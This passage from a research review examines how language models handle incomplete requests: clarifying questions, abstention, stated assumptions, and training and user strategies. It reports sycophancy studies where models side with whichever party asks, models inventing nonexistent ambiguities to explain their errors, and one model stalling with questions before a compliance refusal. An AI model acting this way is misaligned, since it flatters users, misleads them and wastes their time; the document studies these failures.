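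Asking the same question from Ben's side helps separate the two explanations. If Ben mentions only the internet, even an unbiased model might side with him, as it did with Anna. The contradictory verdicts would show that the model had judged too soon at least once, but they wouldn't show sycophancy. If both of them mention both bills and the model still sides with whoever is asking, missing evidence can't be the reason.

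Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *ELEPHANT*, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The models received each conflict from both sides' perspectives, and in 48 percent of cases they told both sides that they weren't in the wrong. The two versions described the same events, so sycophancy is a more likely explanation than missing evidence. Missing evidence could still play some part, because a change of perspective can change which facts stand out.

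The study also found that, on average, the models avoided criticising or challenging the user 45 percentage points more often than people did. Where the models and people had read the same post, missing evidence can't explain the difference. But the readers' votes don't reliably show who was at fault, because the readers had also heard only one side.

Readers on the forum can vote "INFO" when a post doesn't contain enough information for a verdict, which would allow a more direct test of the failure. Researchers could take the posts where many readers voted "INFO" and count how often a model gives a firm verdict anyway. To separate the two causes, they could also add the missing facts in one test and change who is asking in another.

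In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. People also rated sycophantic replies as better. The experiments varied how much the chatbot agreed with the user, not how much it knew about the conflict, so they don't measure the effect of missing evidence. But a chatbot that sides firmly with the user because it has heard only their account could plausibly have the same effect, since the user reads much the same words.

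Users may not notice what is missing either, like the people who read only one side of the argument about merging two schools. Anna may leave out the internet bill because she doesn't think it is relevant, rather than to mislead the chatbot.

### How people read a confident answer

A confident tone can influence people even when the stakes are high. One participant in the medical trial explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

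*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) tested how well people can judge an answer from its wording. In the study, 301 participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right, using the model's explanation but not its internal confidence.

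The researchers scored these estimates by how often a right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one. Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that people didn't get from the explanations.

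In a second experiment, the models' answers began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more confidence. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 when the reply contained only the answer and the statement of confidence, a difference too small to be meaningful. Chatbots often write more than people ask for, which may lead people to trust their answers more than they should.

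When Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which of the model's answers were right. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Participants agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions.

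A newer experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, also found that hedges made people less likely to accept wrong answers. But people learn from a hedge only that they should be careful. A question about how the headache began could have helped the first person with the headache more than "I am not sure", because they already knew how it began.

Steyvers and colleagues used complete questions, so their results show how people respond to confidence in general. Matching a model's wording to its internal confidence would help less when that confidence stays high despite missing information, as it did on questions like the one about Ali's arbitrator.

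## Asking, abstaining or stating an assumption: how to choose and how to train it

A model that detects a missing detail still has to choose how to respond. A question takes up the user's time, but a wrong guess may waste more of it. The right choice depends on how likely the guess is to be correct and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a guess is right with probability p, a wrong answer costs the user L, and a question costs c. If the user's reply would let the model get the answer right, asking costs c and guessing costs (1 − p)L on average. The model should therefore ask when

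(1 − p)L > c

In the snowball problem, p was about 0.6 after the fourth message. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes and that reading and answering a question takes 1 minute. Guessing then wastes 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes on average, so the model should ask. If p were 0.97, as it might be for the same words in an exam paper, guessing would waste 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 minutes on average, and the model should answer. With these figures, guessing and asking take up the same average time when p is 0.95.

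The confidence a model needs before it answers without asking rises with the stakes. If a coding agent's wrong guess would waste a developer's eight-hour day, the agent should ask unless it is about 99.8 percent sure. If a user wants a joke and can get another one in a minute, the model should never ask.

In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) trace this way of thinking to earlier spoken dialogue systems, including one from 2000 in which Eric Horvitz and Tim Paek used expected utility to decide when to seek clarification.

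### Stating the assumption instead

A model can also answer and say what it assumed. This lowers L, because a user who sees a wrong assumption can correct it before acting on the answer.

Suppose correcting a wrong assumption takes 2 minutes. If Jay's user would always notice a wrong assumption, answering "3 hours, if he doesn't lose any" takes up 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 minutes of the user's time on average, slightly less than asking. If the user would notice only half the time, a wrong assumption wastes 11 minutes on average, and the expected loss rises to 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 minutes. With these numbers, stating the assumption takes less time on average than asking only if the user would catch a wrong one more than 97 percent of the time.

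That is plausible for the snowballs, since anyone who knows about the melting will see that "if he doesn't lose any" is false. It is less plausible for a volunteer who reads "assuming the charity is a trust" and has never thought about the charity's legal form. A question would at least make the volunteer look it up.

Stating an assumption is more clearly worthwhile when the model is going to answer anyway. At p = 0.97, a silent guess wastes 0.6 minutes on average. Stating the assumption adds only a few words and cuts that average to 0.33 minutes, even if the user catches only half of the mistakes.

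Abstaining is better when nobody in the conversation can supply the detail and a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. A user who could find the answer elsewhere in 5 minutes loses only that time if the model abstains, compared with 8 minutes if it guesses at p = 0.6.

### When a question doesn't help

The simple rule assumes that the user can answer the question and that the model will then get the answer right. Neither is certain. If r is the chance that the user can answer, and p′ is the model's chance of being right once they have, the model should ask when

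r(p′ − p)L > c

If p′ is close to 1, the question is worth asking even if Jay's user has only about a one-in-eight chance of knowing whether the snowballs melt. r can be high even when the user knows little about the subject. For example, a patient who doesn't know whether a symptom matters can often still say whether they have it.

The value of p′ depends on what the model learned in training. Baan and colleagues tested six models on AmbigQA, a collection of Google searches that often have more than one reading. For example, "the female singer on 'Gimme Shelter'" could mean Merry Clayton, who sang on the recording, or Lisa Fischer, who sang it on tour. When the team replaced the ambiguous questions with clear ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1 to 68.7 percent, but Qwen3-8B's rose only from 33.1 to 33.7 percent.

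Just over half of the questions were ambiguous, so the gain on those was roughly 17 points for Gemini and 1 point for Qwen. If an error wastes 20 minutes, a clear reply from the user would save, on average, about 3.4 minutes with Gemini and 0.2 minutes with Qwen. A question that takes 1 minute would be worth asking only with Gemini. Qwen usually lacked the fact as well as the context, so it would do better to abstain or search the web.

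The rule also needs a good estimate of p, which a model that makes a silent assumption won't have. And c isn't constant, since a fifth question probably annoys people more than the first.

### How often models ask

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built VagueBench, a test of this choice. They started with more than 100,000 requests to a commercial AI assistant and used rules and language models to pick out 4,930 that contained everything needed for a good answer. They then made two vague versions of each request. One hides what the user wants done but keeps the details, and the other also removes most of them.

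For example, one user was looking for a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner at about $120 a head, preferably in a private room. The vaguest version of the request is "Palo Alto Japanese food".

The test set contains 250 complete requests and both vague versions of each. A language model plays the user and reveals a hidden detail only if the tested model asks about it. If a question doesn't match any hidden detail, the simulated user replies with something like "you decide for me". Conversations can last up to ten turns.

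The table shows how often each model's first reply was a question. For complete requests, Zhang and colleagues reported results only for Qwen3.5-27B and the methods they built on it.

| Model | Goal hidden | Goal and most details hidden | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | Not reported |
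| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told it may ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Without instructions or training to do so, the models hardly ever asked clarifying questions. Telling Qwen that it could ask when necessary made it ask far more often, but it got no better at recognising when to ask, and questioned complete requests about as often as vague ones. A more elaborate method, which plans questions by how much uncertainty they should remove, had the same weakness. It asked questions in response to 59 to 62 percent of vague requests and 56 percent of complete ones.

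Training taught the model to tell them apart. It also worked on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which asked clarifying questions in response to roughly 1 percent of vague requests before training and 77 to 82 percent after. The same Llama model trained with CollabLLM, which rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation, asked in response to only 3 to 4 percent. CollabLLM's training covered document editing, coding and mathematics, so the open-ended requests in VagueBench were unfamiliar to that model.

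### Giving each question its own reward

A model rewarded only at the end of a conversation can't easily learn which of its questions helped. Zhang and colleagues' training method, DialogGRPO, scores each question separately.

Before training, another model, GLM-5.1, receives the complete request and generates several questions that an assistant could ask at each point in the conversation. The simulated user answers each question, and the process repeats after each answer. This produces a map of possible conversations. When two conversations reveal the same details, the method merges them so it doesn't explore the same situation twice.

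Each question on the map then gets a reward with two parts:

reward = α × (new details revealed, up to a cap) + average result of the conversations that could follow

A conversation's score is the quality of its final answer minus a small penalty, λ, for each question asked. A question that reveals nothing gets the average score for that point in the conversation, minus λ.

In an invented example for "Palo Alto Japanese food", each new detail is worth 0.1 and λ is 0.05.

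| Question | New details | Average result afterwards | Reward | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which area, and what's your budget?" | 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 3.8 |
| "What's the occasion?" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| "Do you like sushi?" | 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.3 |

To calculate the weights, the method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and applies an exponential function. The model then learns to imitate the questions in proportion to their weights. Here it would imitate the question about area and budget roughly 11 times as strongly as the one about sushi. The model is never given the hidden details.

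Removing the value of later conversations from the reward made final answers cover less of what users wanted, and removing the bonus for new details made the model learn less from each question.

However, scoring individual questions may not be the main reason the model learned when to ask. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that only imitated the best conversations on the map. It asked questions about 82 to 86 percent of vague requests and 6.4 percent of complete ones, close to the full method's rates.

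They attribute the low rate of unnecessary questions to the reward, which they say discourages asking when every available question would reveal little. The formula doesn't seem to do that. If all the questions in a group are equally useless, each has the average reward and gets a weight of 1, so the model still learns to imitate them. The model more likely learned to stop asking from example conversations that ended with an answer.

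### What the scores leave out

VagueBench treats a clarifying question as the right first reply to every vague request. To check this, two graduate students reviewed 100 of these requests and judged that at least 96 percent called for a question. But they saw the complete request beside each vague one, so they knew what was missing. Someone who saw only "Palo Alto Japanese food" might reasonably guess that the user wanted a restaurant.

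Answering some of these requests is sensible under the cost rule. For example, a reply could list a few restaurants with their areas and prices, then ask whether the user needs a private room. This would be useful immediately and easy to correct, but VagueBench counts it as an answer and therefore as a failure to ask. VagueBench also gives no credit for stating an assumption.

The comparison is less one-sided for the quality of the final answers. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1, combining the share of the user's wishes it covered with the share of its content the user had wanted. When only the goal was hidden, GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 while asking about almost nothing, and the trained Qwen model scored 0.64. When most of the details were hidden too, GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 and the Qwen model 0.67. Because these are different models, the gaps don't measure the value of asking, but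 GPT-5.4's scores do show that a model can guess much of what people want.

Asking questions doesn't explain all of the trained model's improvement over the original Qwen either. Its score rose by 0.15 on requests with a hidden goal and by 0.16 on complete requests, where it rarely asked anything, so training seems to have improved its answers in general. The gain was clearly larger only on the vaguest requests, where the score rose by 0.29.

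The scores also don't account for the time it takes to answer questions. A typical request in the vaguest group has about five hidden pieces of information, and the trained model recovered an average of 0.87 pieces per question, so finding them all would take five or six questions. That may be worthwhile when preparing a tax return, but it is a lot to ask of someone choosing a restaurant.

One of the team's own examples shows how little a series of questions can achieve. A user asked about short-term stocks for the following Monday. The trained model asked whether they wanted recommendations or analysis, how much risk they would accept, and whether they were a private investor. It then gave general advice about popular sectors and said that compliance limits prevented it from naming any stocks, which it could have said at the start.

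The habit of asking transferred only partly to other kinds of question. The trained Qwen model asked for clarification on 16 percent of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, up from 1 percent. Google's Gemma 3 27B, trained in the same way, reached 34 percent. Recognising that "Gimme Shelter" had different singers on record and on tour takes specialised knowledge, whereas a missing budget in a restaurant request is easy to notice.

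### Users who don't give clear answers

The simulated user in VagueBench gives a correct and relevant answer whenever the model asks the right question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people are less cooperative and that their results are therefore probably an upper bound.

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with more difficult users. Its 6,120 simulated conversations include six types of user. One type gives precise answers, while the other five reply vaguely, change the subject, contradict themselves, state false information or refuse to clarify. One contradictory user says something is urgent and then says there is no rush. At each point, the model has to choose between answering and asking again.

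Ten leading models of the time tended to answer too soon, and they got worse at deciding whether to ask as conversations grew longer. Luo and colleagues improved the results with a system that divides this decision into steps. It looks for gaps in the request, predicts the type of user, tracks which gaps remain, and then decides whether to ask.

The benchmark generally counts asking again as correct for four of the six types of user, and answering as correct for those who are precise or refuse. Its main measure is the share of correct decisions, so it could favour a model that asks too much. Simply answering a user who refuses is also questionable. Another question would be pointless, but the detail is still missing, so the model should state its assumption or, if the stakes are high, abstain. The benchmark has no separate category for either response.

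Someone who gives a vague reply, such as "sort of, I guess", may not have understood the question or may not know the answer. Rephrasing the question helps only in the first case. Each vague reply is evidence that r in the cost rule is low, so a model should become less likely to ask as vague replies accumulate.

### Using disagreement to decide

A model that could estimate its own uncertainty wouldn't need to ask about everything. In belief-augmented generation, a method from Baan and colleagues, a model answers the same question ten times and then reads its answers. If they agree, it should reply directly. If they reflect different readings of the question, it should ask the user which one they mean. If they contain conflicting facts, it should abstain.

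Without this method, the six models asked or abstained on only 3 percent of questions. When they used it and generated ten more answers after any clarification, their accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 points with the best prompt for each model. Part of this gain comes from skipping hard questions, because the accuracy figure excludes questions on which a model abstained. For the Qwen models, abstention accounted for most of the gain.

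To test whether the ten answers mattered, the team also gave the models the same three options without the answers. Qwen3-14B reached 43 percent accuracy without them and up to 64 percent with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stronger model, gained much less from reading its own attempts, going from 67 percent to at most 70 percent.

The method was poor at deciding when to ask rather than abstain. Depending on the model, 55 to 64 percent of the questions it selected for clarification were ambiguous, compared with 52 to 55 percent of those it answered directly. Models sometimes invented an ambiguity to explain their mistakes. For example, a model that had named different actors for the same film role might ask which adaptation the user meant, even though there was only one. Such a question wastes the user's time and, worse, falsely implies that another adaptation exists.

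*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) instead measured disagreement between five different models. The method grouped their answers by meaning, calculated the entropy, and marked the request as possibly needing clarification if the entropy was at least 0.45. With five answers, the entropy is 0 when they all agree and 0.5 when only one differs, so any disagreement was enough to mark the request. Another model separately judged whether the request lacked important information, and a further check settled any conflict between the two verdicts.

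This process produced about 10,000 training examples, from which a single small model learned to make the decision by itself. On CLAMBER, an existing test of whether a model can tell when a request needs clarification, it was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 53 and 55 percent for two models of the same size without this training.

Yang and colleagues also used entropy to choose what to ask. They generated three questions for each unclear request, simulated the user's answers, and kept the question that most reduced the disagreement between the five models. In a simpler version of the training, leaving out this step lowered the share of questions about the right missing detail from 55 to 43 percent.

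Using several models can reveal an interpretation that one of them never learned, such as the 1967 film of *The Jungle Book*. But like other measures of agreement, neither method can detect an assumption that every answer shares, such as the one behind "3 hours".

### Learning to wait

When a user reveals a request gradually, they may supply the missing detail without being asked. The model then only has to avoid answering too early and use the detail well once it has it. Two training methods aim to teach this.

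In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on school maths problems split into pieces. They began with example conversations in which the assistant waited for the last piece before answering. Early in a conversation, when it was hard to tell what was missing, the assistant said only that it needed more information. Later it asked for a specific detail, and a second model checked that the detail was missing and necessary.

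This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on split problems from 44.7 to 55.6 percent, but the model now held back from answering too often. A second stage corrected this by training the model, as it received the pieces over several turns, to match the token probabilities the original model gave the final answer when it received all the pieces in one message. The score rose to 71.7 percent, about the same as the original model's 71.5 percent with all the pieces at once.

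When Chen and colleagues filled the training conversations with ready-made replies instead of ones the model had just written, the score reached only 60 percent. Training on its own replies seems to have taught the model to cope with whatever it had already put in the context.

The other four models also improved, reaching 92 to 100 percent of their original scores for a single message. Four of the five used 17 to 33 percent fewer tokens per conversation, mainly because they no longer wrote long answers based on guesses. After training, however, the smallest model was 7.6 points less accurate when it received all the pieces together. The training carried over to database queries and app commands, but only after each model had seen 45 to 201 examples of the new task.

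These results show that the models learned to wait, but not that the models' questions were useful. The simulated user revealed the next piece whatever the model said, and the conversations were as long after training as before. So "Go on" might have worked as well as "Do any of them melt?", but it would achieve nothing with a real user who believes the request is complete.

The other method, from Li, rewards abstention directly. In some training conversations, the model is given every piece of a problem and earns 1 point for a correct final answer. Others end before every piece is given, and the model earns 1 point if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". Training starts with complete problems in a single message and moves to longer conversations as the model improves. This raised the score on split tasks and increased the rate of correct abstention from 33.5 to 73.4 percent.

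A model gets the same reward for abstaining whether it identifies melting as a possibility or fails to identify what is missing. A product using this method would have to turn "Abstain" into something a person could act on.

The reward also treats a wrong answer and an unnecessary abstention as equally bad, since both earn nothing. After Jay's fourth message, if the chance that nothing else matters is 0.6, answering "3 hours" earns about 0.59 points on average and abstaining earns 0.4, so a model that had learned this reward perfectly would answer. But if a mistake wastes 20 minutes and a question takes 1 minute, the model should ask unless it is 95 percent sure. Developers can shift the balance by including more unfinished conversations in training or by penalising wrong answers, but no single setting suits both a request for a joke, where a mistake does little harm, and a request where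 a mistake could delete a database.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers could set out such a balance in their written norms, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The February 2025 version included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to the list in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate.

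OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) also says that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling the effects of their actions on the outside world. This fits the cost rule, because an agent that can undo its mistakes has less reason to interrupt. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced the most recent changes to the Model Spec on 18 August. They clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises and add a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The announcement doesn't mention clarifying questions.

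OpenAI reports that in its own tests, overall compliance with the Spec was 72 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole document, so they don't show how often the models ask when they should. On VagueBench, GPT-5.4 asked about at most 10.8 percent of the vague requests. That doesn't necessarily break the guideline, since "when appropriate" sets no threshold for asking.

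Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. It says Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask for clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude should also not convey more confidence than it has. On long autonomous tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, the constitution suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. A choice made this way is a stated assumption that does less harm if it is wrong.

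## What users can do, and how well it works

Users can't retrain a model, but they decide what goes into the context and when to start a new conversation. Experiments give good support for putting the whole request in one message, and fairly good support for restating the requirements in a new conversation when the current one becomes confused. There is much less evidence for prompts that tell the model to ask questions, state its assumptions or make a plan.

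### Put the whole request in one message

When the first message contains all the instructions, the model has fewer details to guess and no earlier guesses of its own to read. The original comparison of complete and split instructions used models that are now old, but *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the *Found in Conversation* team) made a similar comparison with eight models, most of them newer. It adapted 414 of the same maths, Python, database and app-command tasks. Average accuracy was 91.7 percent when the instructions came in one message and 55.4 percent when they were split over several turns. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 95 to 61 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna from 93 to 63. Luna lost only 13.7 points in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the details of the test.

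A user who can't give all the details at once should probably start with the one that rules out a misreading. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, give the example of a user who wants to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The model assumes a board meeting, and the user then explains that the review is about a failed software release. They tested two Gemini 2.5 models on writing, planning and coding tasks with similarly ambiguous openings. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 50 percent of the time when the clarifying detail came first and 43 percent when the ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55 and 46 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

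The models did worst on coding, with a success rate of 24 percent compared with 69 percent for writing. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption in code becomes part of the program's structure, while a writer can often correct a wrong assumption by changing a single passage. A complete first message may therefore help most when the user is asking for a program.

Writing the message takes time, which is hardly worthwhile for a joke. Users also have to know which details matter, and the people acting as patients in the medical trial often didn't.

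Combining a conversation into one message doesn't improve results on every task, either. *DailySafe* (2026) tests models' awareness of safety in everyday conversations that include images. When it combined each conversation into one request, one of the benchmark's two scores fell for 9 of 16 models. GPT-6 Sol dropped from 92.5 to 89.7 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at about 93, and Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 70.8 to 77.3.

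### Restate the request or start again

A user who has already given a request in pieces can restate it in the same conversation or a new one. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of restating it, on the four tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. In the first, a final restatement, the simulated user told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, listed every piece again and asked for another attempt. In the second, a running restatement, each message repeated all the earlier pieces before adding a new one.

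| How the request arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, then a final restatement | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Running restatement in every message | 65.3 | 61.8 |

For GPT-4o, the final restatement recovered about half of the loss and the running restatement about a fifth.

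The final restatement is hard to use in practice because, as Laban and colleagues point out, nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. A user could get around this by restating the request just before acting on an answer. But in the experiment, the system had already checked the simulated user's answers and found them wrong, which real users can't count on. Jay's user might read "3 hours" and see no reason to object. The experiment also can't show whether restating a request might make a correct answer wrong, because each conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly.

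A running restatement avoids the problem of timing, but it takes more work because each message repeats all the earlier pieces. With five pieces, the user sends 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 instead of 5.

Starting again probably works better than either. GPT-4o failed in 40.9 percent of the split conversations, and the final restatement fixed 43 percent of those failures (17.5 points). When GPT-4o received the same pieces in one message, with no earlier conversation, it failed only 9.1 percent of the time. Even if all those failures were on requests that had also failed when split, a fresh start would fix (40.9 − 9.1)/40.9, or 78 percent, of the original failures. Real users may do less well, because the team had discarded instructions whose scores dropped too much when the pieces were listed in one message.

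Laban and colleagues advise users to gather their requirements together and, if they have time, try again in a new conversation. They note that users of Cursor, a coding tool, also recommend starting new conversations often. But a new conversation loses useful work along with the mistakes, so a user who wants to keep a draft has to copy it over.

In newer tests on GPT-5.5, restating the full current request at every turn again helped only partly. Tack and colleagues also tried a method that takes much less effort, reminding the model at every turn to go back over the conversation before answering. This helped but didn't close the gap.

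When a model searches for documents, how much a restatement helps depends on the search system. Handa and Azad tested both kinds of restatement with three models, using only the latest message as the search query. The final restatement recovered 92 to 123 percent of the loss with three retrieval systems but only 7 to 39 percent with four others. A figure above 100 means the model did better than with the original question. The three successful systems first pick out names or keywords, while the others search with the text more or less as the user wrote it. Users of a chat product usually can't tell which kind of system it uses.

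### What to put in the new message

A consolidated message should state only the requirements that still apply. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user buying four bags for a total of $300 suggests buying two instead, then either accepts or rejects the change. The team tested changes like this both in a single message and over several turns.

| What the user wrote | One message | Several turns |
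|---|---|---|
| Original request | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Original request, plus a change the user rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |
| Original request, plus a change the user accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Changed request, stated directly | 90.9% | Not tested |

Writing "two bags" is safer than writing "four bags, no, make it two", even when nothing else is in the context. The effect was smaller in stronger models but still present. Including a rejected change in a single message lowered accuracy by about 2 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 6 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. Pasting an entire old conversation into a new one would include all the abandoned ideas.

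Laban and colleagues suggest that users save effort by asking the model, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far", and copying the result into a new conversation. They didn't test this. Their evidence comes from lists of the user's actual requirements, but a model's summary may also include its own guesses.

Suppose the user asking about Jay's snowballs requests a summary before mentioning the melting. The model might write, "Jay needs 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses none," though the user never said that Jay loses none. If the user pastes the summary into a new conversation, the guess looks like something the user said, and the model has no earlier messages to compare it with. Lin and colleagues warn that a summary can keep the content of a conversation without showing what was still undecided.

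Liu and colleagues' mediator is some evidence that a model can write a good consolidated request, though a plain summary helped much less. Users can follow the mediator's rule of taking facts only from the user's messages. They can ask the model to list what they said, with open questions separate, and delete anything they don't recognise. This takes a minute or two and works only if they read the list carefully.

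### Why a lower temperature doesn't fix it

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, it nearly always chooses the most probable one. Developers can often change the setting, though most chat products don't offer it to users.

Laban and colleagues found that lowering the temperature made GPT-4o much more reliable when instructions were complete, but helped less when they were split. Going from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points with complete instructions, and from 41.0 to 31.8 with split ones. Setting the simulated user's temperature to 0 as well only brought the split figure down to 29.7. GPT-4o mini's unreliability with split instructions rose slightly, from 49.8 to 51.0, when only its own temperature was lowered.

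The team attributes this to small differences that build up over a conversation. Even at temperature 0, commercial models don't always produce the same text twice. One different word in an early reply can change what the user says next, which changes the following reply, and so on.

Greater consistency wouldn't supply a missing detail anyway.

### Asking for questions, assumptions or a plan

Users can tell a model in one sentence that it may ask questions, but the effect is unreliable. Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score on split instructions rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. It gained 7 points on Python functions and 3 on database queries, lost 6 on app commands, and barely changed on maths. Newer models may follow this kind of instruction more closely, but in the VagueBench tests it also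 led Qwen to question complete requests.

Users can instead ask the model to list its assumptions. Anthropic (2026) recommends similar instructions, such as "Tell me what you're uncertain about", in its *AI Fluency Index*, a study of how people use Claude. The study didn't test whether these instructions improve answers, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because users can correct an assumption only if they can see it. However, a model can list only the assumptions it can identify, and it may write a long list of harmless ones.

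A model may also consider alternatives and still fail to use them. Lin and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning could reduce the wrong commitments visible in a model's reasoning without reliably improving the final result. The benefit of an assumption list probably depends on the user checking it. Asking "What fact would change your answer?" may work better, because the reply gives the user something to look up. If the model had answered "3 hours", a good reply would be "if he loses any snowballs".

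Asking such questions throughout a conversation may reduce accuracy. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, average accuracy over several turns fell from 55.4 to 51.0 percent when the user asked two questions about a requirement without changing anything. Four such pairs of questions lowered it by about 8 points on four of the models. Users can avoid some of these extra turns by asking for the model's assumptions in their first message.

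A plan gives the user another chance to catch a mistake before the model builds on it, and a plan for a program is much quicker to read than the program. In the closest test, a small controlled experiment, Lin and colleagues had models resolve what was unclear before writing an answer. This eliminated both early commitment to a wrong reading and traces of that reading in the final answer. The result supports settling open questions first, but skimming a plan won't necessarily settle them.

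Planning can also require a lot of computation. Handa and Azad tested a retrieval system in which the model plans its own searches. It lost only 2 points when questions arrived in pieces, but it made about 47 model calls per conversation, compared with 7 for a simpler system, and its answers were among the least accurate.

Lin and colleagues also found that explicitly cancelling the old interpretation reduced the traces it left. A user with the memo could write, "This isn't for the board. Discard that draft and start again," instead of only adding that the release failed.

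### Asking for a second opinion

Asking a model "Are you sure?" is often a poor way to check its answer. Lachenmaier and colleagues found that some models abandon right answers when a user asks this, while others keep wrong ones.

A specific objection gives the model more information than a general challenge. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), which studies how to repair failed conversations, cites earlier research showing that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often correct an error once shown where it is. "Does that allow for melting?" is therefore a better question than "Are you sure?", though only a user who already suspects the problem can ask it.

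A user who doesn't know where to look for errors can give the model the facts in a new conversation and compare the answers. The evidence for this is indirect. Models could often identify their own false claims when researchers asked about those claims separately, and they tend to be less likely to stick to an answer that isn't presented as their own. It seems best to leave out the first answer so that the model can't simply endorse it.

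A user can ask the same question in a new conversation and compare the answers. If they differ, the user can look for the assumption behind the difference. Agreement is less informative, because the model lacks the same information in both conversations.

### What people actually do

For the *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 checked each conversation for 11 useful behaviours. Users told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in only 30 percent of the conversations. In 85.7 percent, they built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so that rate is probably lower across all uses of Claude.

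Users who built on earlier replies were 4 times as likely as other users to point out missing context and 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. This doesn't show that continuing a conversation makes people more critical. Someone who notices a missing detail usually has to send another message to say so, and that message may count as building on the reply.

In about 12 percent of the conversations, Claude produced something such as code or a document. In these, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. They may have trusted work that looked finished, and they may also have tested it outside the chat, for example by running the code, which the study couldn't measure. If they did check less, that is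 especially concerning for code, because the Gemini models did so badly at coding after an ambiguous start.

Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation and refine the first reply, whereas Laban and colleagues advise them to leave a conversation that has gone wrong. Both can be good advice. It makes sense to continue while the replies are improving and to start again when the model keeps returning to an assumption the user has already corrected.

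Some evidence suggests that users' corrections help language models complete long tasks. The Decoder describes an Anthropic report that estimates Claude's success by how long a task would take. For requests sent through the programming interface, success fell to 50 percent for tasks of about 3.5 hours. In Claude.ai chats, the estimated figure was about 19 hours, which the researchers attribute to users correcting Claude. But the difference may also arise because people bring different tasks to chats or give up on those that seem unlikely to succeed.

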